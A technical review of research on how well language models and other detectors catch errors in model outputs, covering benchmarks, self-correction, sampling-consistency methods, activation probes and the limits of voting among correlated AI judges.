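When GPT-4 flagged a response, it was usually right, but it missed nearly 90% of the faulty responses on two of the three tasks. Llama 2 had much higher recall only because it flagged most responses, good or bad. The published accuracies imply that its false alarm rate was between 70% and 84%, so its informedness was at most 7 points. GPT-4's informedness was about 47 points on problem writing and about 10 on each of the other tasks. Of the 12 models, those ranked higher on general benchmarks tended to have higher precision, but lower recall on fact checking and answerability.

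Human experts had F1 scores of 90.0, 95.5 and 90.5 on the three tasks, based on 35 responses from each. Part of their lead may be because they were better briefed than the models. Annotators had nine pages of instructions and practised with feedback until they understood them. The definition of an error is also strict, so a fact-checking response that reaches the right conclusion still counts as wrong if it skips one piece of the claim. A detector that looked mainly at the conclusion would miss this error.

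GPT-4 had particular trouble detecting GPT-4's mistakes. When the January 2024 version checked Llama 2's responses, its recall was 54.8% on fact checking and 62.1% on answerability, compared with about 12% on GPT-4's. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 all had lower recall on Llama 2's mistakes than on GPT-4's in these two tasks, so Llama 2's mistakes weren't easier for every model to detect. A plausible explanation is that the two versions of GPT-4 misread the same evidence and treated the same false details as true.

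Small changes to the prompt had large effects on recall. Asking models to detect errors, instead of asking whether the response was valid, raised recall by 17 points on average. Swapping the order of the two possible verdicts changed recall by 16 points with one wording and 27 with the other. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that models tend to choose the first option, but the prompts in their appendix list the options in the opposite order to the one they describe, so it is uncertain whether models tend to choose the first or the second. Neither change had much effect on the strongest models, so rewording the prompt would not have fixed their low recall.

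Kamoi and colleagues also tried three common ways to improve a detector, none of which helped consistently:

- They asked each model the same question five times and took the majority verdict, using 50 responses per task. GPT-4 caught three more errors in problem writing, one more in fact checking and one fewer in answerability.
- They took a majority vote over 12 verdicts, from three open models with four prompts each. The vote caught only 17% to 28% of GPT-4's errors, because the two more cautious models outvoted Llama 2.
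- They added written steps, which told the model to read the task, read the response and check each requirement in turn. This changed GPT-4's recall by less than five points in either direction. Claude 3 Opus gained about 20 points on problem writing but lost 32 on fact checking.

### Early tests of self-correction

Other early work measured whether a model's answers improved after it reviewed them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

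Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues also used the answer key this way, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Results also depended on the review prompt. Llama 2 scored 62% on school mathematics before review. Its score fell to 43.5% with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 58% with a more neutral prompt to verify the answer and explain.

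These results combine detection with correction. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two separately. Its benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, consists of 2,186 worked solutions to five kinds of puzzle. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, so the mistakes are natural, and each solution is labeled with its first wrong step, if there is one. The mistakes are simple. For example, while sorting four words alphabetically, PaLM 2 leaves out "hypochlorite" partway through. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, for only 52.9% of solutions.

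Models were better at repairing errors once they had the location. In *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024), the model generates eight new versions of the wrong step, a program picks one that differs from the original, and the model continues from there. This corrected more answers than it spoiled. Restarting from a random step corrected fewer and spoiled more, so the benefit did not come only from having another try.

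Tyen and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for the location of an error. GPT-4 scored 39.8% when it judged the whole solution at once and 52.9% when it gave a yes or no for each step in a separate call. When it also wrote out its reasoning for each step, it scored 43.4%. Scores with this third method varied widely by task, with 90.7% on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects and 10.3% on logical deduction.

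Models also rejected more correct solutions when they made more checks. If each check has a false alarm rate f and the checks are independent, a correct solution with n steps passes all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. At a 5% false alarm rate per step, a checker would reject 46% of correct 12-step solutions. The benchmark results understate this problem because most of the benchmark's solutions contain a mistake.

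More recent models do far better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested reasoning models on the same benchmark. The table compares OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, with GPT-4's results from 2023. The middle column shows GPT-4's results with the best of the three prompts for each puzzle, chosen after seeing the results.

| Puzzle | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
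|---|---|---|---|
| Completing brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

The 2023 finding that leading models cannot reliably locate simple reasoning errors therefore no longer holds, although word sorting remains difficult. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark, which has been public since 2023. But von Recum and colleagues also tested two versions of one Qwen3 model, and the version trained to reason at length scored 50.8% on word sorting, while the other scored 2.8%. Both scored about 76% on arithmetic.

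### The same error as the model's text or the user's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't reconsider what it has already written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. For example, when the user asks for 1 + 1 and the reply already reads "The answer is 3", the model may stop there, even though it points out that the answer is 2 when the same sentence is in the user's message.

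Tsui counts how often the model reaches the right final answer in each version, and defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's text) / (success rate with the error in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0% means that the model corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 100% means that it corrects only the user's. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The table gives the 14 models' average success rates.

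| Questions | Source of the errors | Model's text | User's text | Model's text, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | Simple rules | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems | GPT-4.1, on instruction | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder mathematics problems | Other models' natural mistakes | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

These models could evidently correct many of the errors but usually didn't try. Who wrote the error may not be the whole reason, since a user's message calls for a reply in a way that a completed sentence in the model's own turn doesn't. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

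Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary collections of example conversations seldom show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. In five such datasets, the median example contained no words or phrases like "wait", "however" or "hold on". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median counts were 30 and 170 per example, though those examples are also much longer.

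To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and the blind spot fell by 76%. On school mathematics, the model's success rate on errors in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its success rate on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also reduced the measured blind spot, but most of the reduction came from the model's improvement on its own errors. More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a habit of rechecking rather than new mathematical facts.

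Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Von Recum and colleagues found similar resilience when they inserted wrong steps, invented facts or random characters into the working of open reasoning models. The models usually still reached the right answer, although some kinds of interference more than tripled the length of their working. Even seemingly harmless paraphrasing lowered accuracy, and it removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check".

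These experiments show the effect of authorship, but not how well a model handles its natural mistakes, because all the errors came from outside the model being tested. Tsui tested natural mistakes separately in three small models, using ones that each model had made and left uncorrected. When the mistake appeared in the user's message, the models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 9.9% of the time on one set of its own mistakes, or 12.4% without the hardest problems, compared with 65.2% on errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted into school mathematics.

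The main reason for this difference is probably selection, since natural mistakes usually occur on problems that are hard for the model, while someone can insert an error into a problem it would otherwise solve. Some of the 4–11% may also be lucky second attempts. For these small models, presenting an answer as someone else's would correct about one natural mistake in ten at most, so the 64.5% figure does not mean that a fresh conversation would let models correct most of their mistakes.

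### Reasoning models on natural mistakes in proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses the mistakes of strong models. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a checker cannot simply compare final results. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics or a related field, labelled 1,860 steps. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, before further rounds of review.

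The grading is strict. A step is wrong if it contains a mistake, lacks adequate support or depends on an earlier wrong step, and a solution is correct only if every step is. By this standard, 158 of the 200 solutions are wrong. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 detectors, including these:

| Detector | Wrong solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | First wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
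| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 14.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.7% | 11.9% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 75.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 2.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

GPT-5 caught 148 of the 158 wrong solutions and raised six false alarms. Its F1 was 95, compared with 88 for flagging everything. On ReaLMistake, no detector did better than flagging everything on GPT-4's responses. The 2024 finding that the strongest models miss most natural mistakes is therefore out of date, although the tasks are different. It still holds for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which do not reason at length and approved almost everything. Mahmud's test on circuit designs showed that newer models also do well outside mathematics.

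Detecting that a proof is wrong is easier than finding the error. A wrong solution counts as caught if the detector rejects any step, even a correct one. GPT-5 found the first wrong step in only 63% of wrong solutions when asked for it directly.

Labelling every step and taking the first one marked wrong worked better for the strongest models. On the score that ProcessBench calls F1, GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8. Some weaker models did worse, such as ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Unlike GPT-4 in the earlier step-by-step tests, these models labelled all the steps in a single reply. Pandit and colleagues recommend testing both prompts on whichever model will do the checking.

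Longer reasoning helped too. When gpt-oss-120B went from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its score for labelling steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Repeating the check hardly helped a smaller version of the model on its lowest setting, even when Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 16 attempts.

The three generators also checked their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own work than in the other models' work. This may be because its errors are subtler, rather than because it is weak at self-critique, since they were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three checkers to catch. The generator's strength therefore seems to matter more here than whether a model is checking its own work.

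On most problems, each model judged its own steps correctly more often than it had written them correctly. If a model had approved every step, the two rates would have been equal, so the models were detecting some of their own mistakes. The 2023 conclusion that models cannot judge their own reasoning no longer holds as a general rule. These results don't show whether repeated rounds of self-correction improve the final answer.

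Many of the remaining errors are omissions. Seed-OSS-36B approved a step in which Gemini showed that an identity holds at a single point and then claimed that it holds everywhere. It also approved a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that left out a case. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found the same weakness with synthetic errors in explanations of judgements about images. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected between 70% and 94% of inserted contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. The omission verdicts also varied when the same model checked the same item five times. To detect an omission, the checker has to work out what should have been there, without a specific passage to object to.

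## Comparing repeated answers and reading internal activations

Some detectors compare several answers from the generator to the same question, and others read the numbers that the generator's network computes while it writes an answer. Neither kind needs a model to judge whether the answer is correct.

Comparing answers is informative because a model's output is partly random. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks either the most probable token or a random one, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and zero means none. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that starts "Lionel Messi is a". Messi is so famous that "footballer" is likely to get a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the probability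 spreads over many occupations. Repeated samples will mostly agree about Messi and disagree about John Smith, so disagreement suggests that the answer is a guess.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT was an early detector built on this idea. It needs only the text that a model produces, and its most accurate version has three steps:

1. The generator writes a passage at temperature zero, then 20 more passages at temperature 1 in reply to the same request.
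2. For each sentence of the first passage, a model answers whether each of the 20 samples supports it.
3. The sentence's suspicion score is the share of samples that do not support it.

A sentence that 18 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.9.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. 73% of the sentences contain an error, and the errors are natural mistakes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A random detector scores the base rate. The last column covers the harder task of finding entirely invented sentences in passages that are not entirely invented.

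| Detector | Any error | Invented sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Samples, compared by a small contradiction model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Samples, compared by a prompted model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| The real Wikipedia paragraph, compared by a prompted model | 93.6 | 65.3 |

GPT-3's own samples were almost as useful as the real Wikipedia text on the first task, but clearly less useful on the harder task of separating invention from fact within a passage. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human scores for whole passages only from 78.3 to 76.5.

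### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a method that compares exact wording would count them as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

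1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1. Also take one answer at a low temperature, which is the answer to be judged right or wrong.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. GPT-3.5 made this decision in the main experiments.
3. Give each group a probability p and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, over the groups.

A group's p comes from the probabilities that the generator assigned to the answers in it. If those probabilities are unavailable, p can be the group's share of the samples, which worked about as well.

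Suppose the question is which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Seven of ten samples give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, two give KRAS G12D, and one names another protein. With natural logarithms, which measure entropy in units called nats, the result is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten identical answers score 0, whether they are right or wrong, and ten different ones score ln 10, or about 2.30. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the score would still be 0.80 if the seven matching answers were wrong.

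The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of the time on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true after showing it the sampled alternatives. The errors were natural, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that normally accompany some of the questions so that the models would make more errors.

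In a test on longer texts, GPT-4's biographies of 21 people were split into 150 claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score came from the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. These scores also identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Synthetic errors are a poor test of both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. If someone changes a correct birth year in a passage, the samples will still contain the original year, so SelfCheckGPT should find the change easily. A natural mistake may recur in the samples, which would make it harder to find. The basic form of semantic entropy can't detect an altered final answer, because its score depends only on the question and the samples.

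Semantic entropy is designed to detect what its inventors call confabulations, which are wrong answers that would change with a different random seed. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the generator's activations, so it doesn't require sampling several answers. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the generator's network computes for each token. The probe can be a single weighted sum or a network with a few layers. To train one, researchers have the generator answer thousands of questions with known answers, label each response right or wrong, and save the activations from a chosen layer and token. The probe then learns to predict the label from the activations. A trained probe adds almost no computation to each answer,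 but it requires access to the generator's internals and must be retrained for every generator.

Probes are usually trained on labeled answers from the generator itself, so they learn from errors it made rather than synthetic ones. But they can also learn shortcuts. For example, if wrong answers in the training set tend to be longer, a probe that measures length will look accurate until it is tested on a dataset where wrong answers aren't longer.

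In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word is accurate. The added word is accurate half the time for every kind of answer, so the probe cannot predict its accuracy from the answer's length or style alone.

Probes for three small models (two to three billion parameters), trained on answers to 20,000 trivia questions, had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 on new questions from the same dataset, 0.68 to 0.74 on a second dataset, and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third dataset about more obscure subjects. On the second and third datasets, they beat ordinary probes, which are trained on right-or-wrong labels, in five of six comparisons, but the ordinary probes did better on the original dataset for two of the three models. The two kinds of probe also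 read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference in performance. The labels for the obscure questions are also less reliable, because the models often asked for clarification and the automatic matching counted that as a wrong answer.

A broader test gave worse results. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. Its main score measures how much the remaining answers improve as the detector discards the ones it rates most likely to be wrong, from 0 for random discarding to 1 for perfect ordering. The table shows results for a simple probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

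| The probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets with different tasks | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the probability of the answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

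The last row is the probability that the generator gave to its whole answer, which requires no training. On short answers from unfamiliar datasets, only one trained method beat it, and only for one of the two generators in the mildest setting. That method combined a probe with the probability. On long answers, neither the probes nor the probability did much better than chance outside the training data. When a language model labeled the long answers, the same probe kept 24% to 42% of its original score on unfamiliar data, compared with 9% to 38% when an automatic consistency score labeled them.

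Probes trained on each dataset separately still work, so the signal is still present in new data, but the pattern that indicates a correct answer seems to change from one kind of task to another. Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier papers and found that claims that probes are robust often rest on synthetic test data, which may help explain why published conclusions conflict.

Activations can carry information about an error before the error appears. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes text through the same layers several times. The study used only responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens. A probe on the activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong,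 so these figures are imprecise.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how detectors perform when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. They took the model's answer at temperature zero, then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differs in meaning. These categories depend on the settings, since a higher temperature or more samples would turn some self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones.

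They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

For the detection tests, Tan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent, with the same number of wrong and correct answers in each. They then tried four families of detector:

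- **Probability.** The score comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.
- **Self-critique.** The model judges its own answer, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True".
- **Consistency.** The score is semantic entropy.
- **Probes.** A small network reads the activations at the last token. It trains either on the same dataset or on the other one.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models and two datasets.

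| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-critique | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy went from the best of the training-free methods to slightly worse than chance. This is almost built into the definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, which is the lowest suspicion score possible. Some correct answers vary a little and therefore look more suspicious than the errors. Suppose a share q of the correct answers has an entropy above zero. Each self-consistent error then ranks below those answers and ties with the rest, so

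AUROC = ½ × (1 − q)

This cannot exceed 0.5. An average of 0.46 would correspond to about 8% of correct answers varying. Individual results ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Two were above 0.5, presumably because the detector's samples or weights differed from those that defined the errors.

The drop in the other three families is more informative because it does not follow from the definition. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it also tends to assign that answer a high probability and to approve it when asked. The activations also look more like those behind a correct answer, and the probes in the right-hand column did worse even though they were trained specifically on self-consistent errors. These probes still did much better than chance, so activations contain some information about these errors that repeated answers do not.

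*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) later reported similar failures in two open models. Among answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.535 and 0.516. A measure of how widely the final layer spread its probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

Reasoning may make wrong answers more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without otherwise changing the model. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. In some cases, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

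### Adding a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues' remedy relies on different models repeating different mistakes. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Their cross-model probe passes the question and the generator's answer through a second model and trains another probe on the activations there. The second model does not write an answer of its own. The final suspicion score is

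score = (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

where s₁ is the score from the generator's activations, s₂ is the score from the second model's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they trained on the other one. It improved results on inconsistent errors by about 0.03 in both cases. The gain is largest where ordinary probes are weakest, but self-consistent errors remain harder to detect.

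Some of the gain may come from using a stronger model, not merely a different one. Tan and colleagues compared several second models on Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, where the generator's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
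| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave the generator's activations zero weight. But the small Llama model also helped, even though its probe alone was slightly worse than the generator's, so a different model can add information without being stronger.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a related method, which measures how improbable the generator's answer is under a second model. This requires no labels and no additional generated answers. Neither approach helps when both models make the same error, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share some of their confident mistakes.

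### How much current models still vary

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%.

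The 86% does not measure random variation alone, because it also requires success on four different questions. The results for repeated tries at the same question separate the two. They give the chance that four tries would all be right, all be wrong, or be a mixture:

| Model | All four right | Mixture | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 95.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
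| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Four of these models gave a mixture of right and wrong answers more often than four wrong ones, so sampling again would expose many of their errors. It would expose few of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors unless the wrong answers differed from one another. They might differ, since a model that miscounts every time may reach different numbers.

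These proportions may not apply to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that earlier models had got wrong at least once, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. On another visual task, clicking the right point in an image, *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that a second call to the same model repeated 83% of GPT-6.1's errors, 73% of Gemini 3.8's and 64% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Comparing two of GPT-6.1's answers caught 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing its answer with another model's caught 14.

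### When the methods are worth their cost

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Semantic entropy needs about ten extra answers per question, plus calls to compare them. Passages in the SelfCheckGPT experiment averaged eight sentences, so checking one took 20 more passages and about 160 yes-or-no questions. The small contradiction model makes those comparisons with less computation and was almost as accurate on the main task. Yarin Gal, the senior author of the semantic entropy study, argued in a University of Oxford announcement that the extra computation is well worth it where reliability matters. That is reasonable for short factual answers but harder to justify for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer, especially if reasoning also makes its errors more consistent.

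A team can run a small test of whether sampling will help by taking 100 natural mistakes from its own task, asking the model each question ten more times, and counting how many answers change. If 70 of the wrong answers never change, a consistency detector can catch at most the other 30 without also flagging every correct answer that never changes. Sampling suits a model whose wrong answers usually change when it is asked again, particularly when the team has no labelled data and can see only the model's text.

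A probe is a better choice when the team runs the model itself, handles many similar questions and has labelled answers from the same task. Labelling is then the main expense, since checking another million answers takes very little compute. If the questions later change, the team needs new labels to find out whether the probe still works. The answer's probability takes even less compute to obtain, so it is worth testing before either method, on labelled answers produced with the reasoning setting the model will use.

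## Combining the verdicts of several models

If one detector misses an error, a second may catch it. A team can combine any detectors, including prompted models, probes and consistency checks. The benefit depends on how often the detectors miss different errors. Language models often make correlated errors, meaning that they get the same items wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent.

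### Ways to combine detectors

The simplest rule is to flag an output if any detector flags it. If two detectors each have 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and they err independently, both miss an error with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84% of errors. Both leave a correct output unflagged with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the false alarm rate rises to 19%. If the two always give the same verdict, the pair still has 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate but uses twice the compute.

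Other rules produce fewer false alarms but have lower recall. The table assumes independent detectors, and the last column assumes that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong.

| Rule | Recall | False alarm rate | Informedness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 24% |
| Two, flag if either does | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 19% |
| Two, flag only if both do | 36% | 1% | 35 points | 65% |
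| Three, flag if any does | 94% | 27% | 67 points | 15% |
| Three, majority vote | 65% | 3% | 62 points | 55% |

A weighted vote gives better detectors more influence. If the detectors are independent, each flag adds ln(recall / false alarm rate) to the log-odds that the output is wrong, and each pass adds ln((1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate)). For these detectors, these amounts are +1.79 and −0.81. At a 5% base rate, one flag raises the probability of an error to 24%, and two flags raise it to 65%. But if the second detector always repeats the first, the true probability after two flags is still 24%, and a weighted vote that assumes independence would wrongly put it at 65%.

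In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute checks every output and passes some of them to a second detector that uses more. If the first detector passes on only the outputs it flagged, the cascade flags an output only when both detectors do. If it passes on only the outputs it didn't flag, the cascade flags an output when either detector does. Many cascades instead pass on the outputs the first detector is least confident about.

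In a debate, models read one another's arguments before the final verdict, so the effect on recall and false alarms depends on which models' arguments change the others' answers.

### Condorcet's theorem and effective votes

The usual argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. With nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time.

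Majority voting raises recall only when the typical detector already catches more than half of the errors. Nine independent detectors that each catch 40% of errors would catch only 27% by majority vote. This is one reason the vote failed on ReaLMistake, where most of the models flagged few errors.

Independence is harder to satisfy, because some errors are difficult for every model to notice. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the effect for two detectors. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

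share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.391, both miss 25% of errors, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. Flagging an output when either detector flags it would give 75% recall instead of 84%.

For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics:

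effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

An average of k correlated votes varies as much as an average of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula gives k when the errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0) and 1 when they are perfectly correlated (φ = 1). For nine judges with φ = 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would supply only 1/φ, or about 2.6, effective votes.

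### A panel of nine judges

The value of 0.391 comes from Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to pick the better of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

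Kohli estimated how well independent voting would work by simulating judges with the same error patterns as the real ones but drawing each vote separately. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others. Kohli repeated the analysis on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies.

| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Independent voting | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
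| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel of nine judges scored 7 to 22 points lower than it would have if the judges' errors were independent, and it never clearly beat its best member. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

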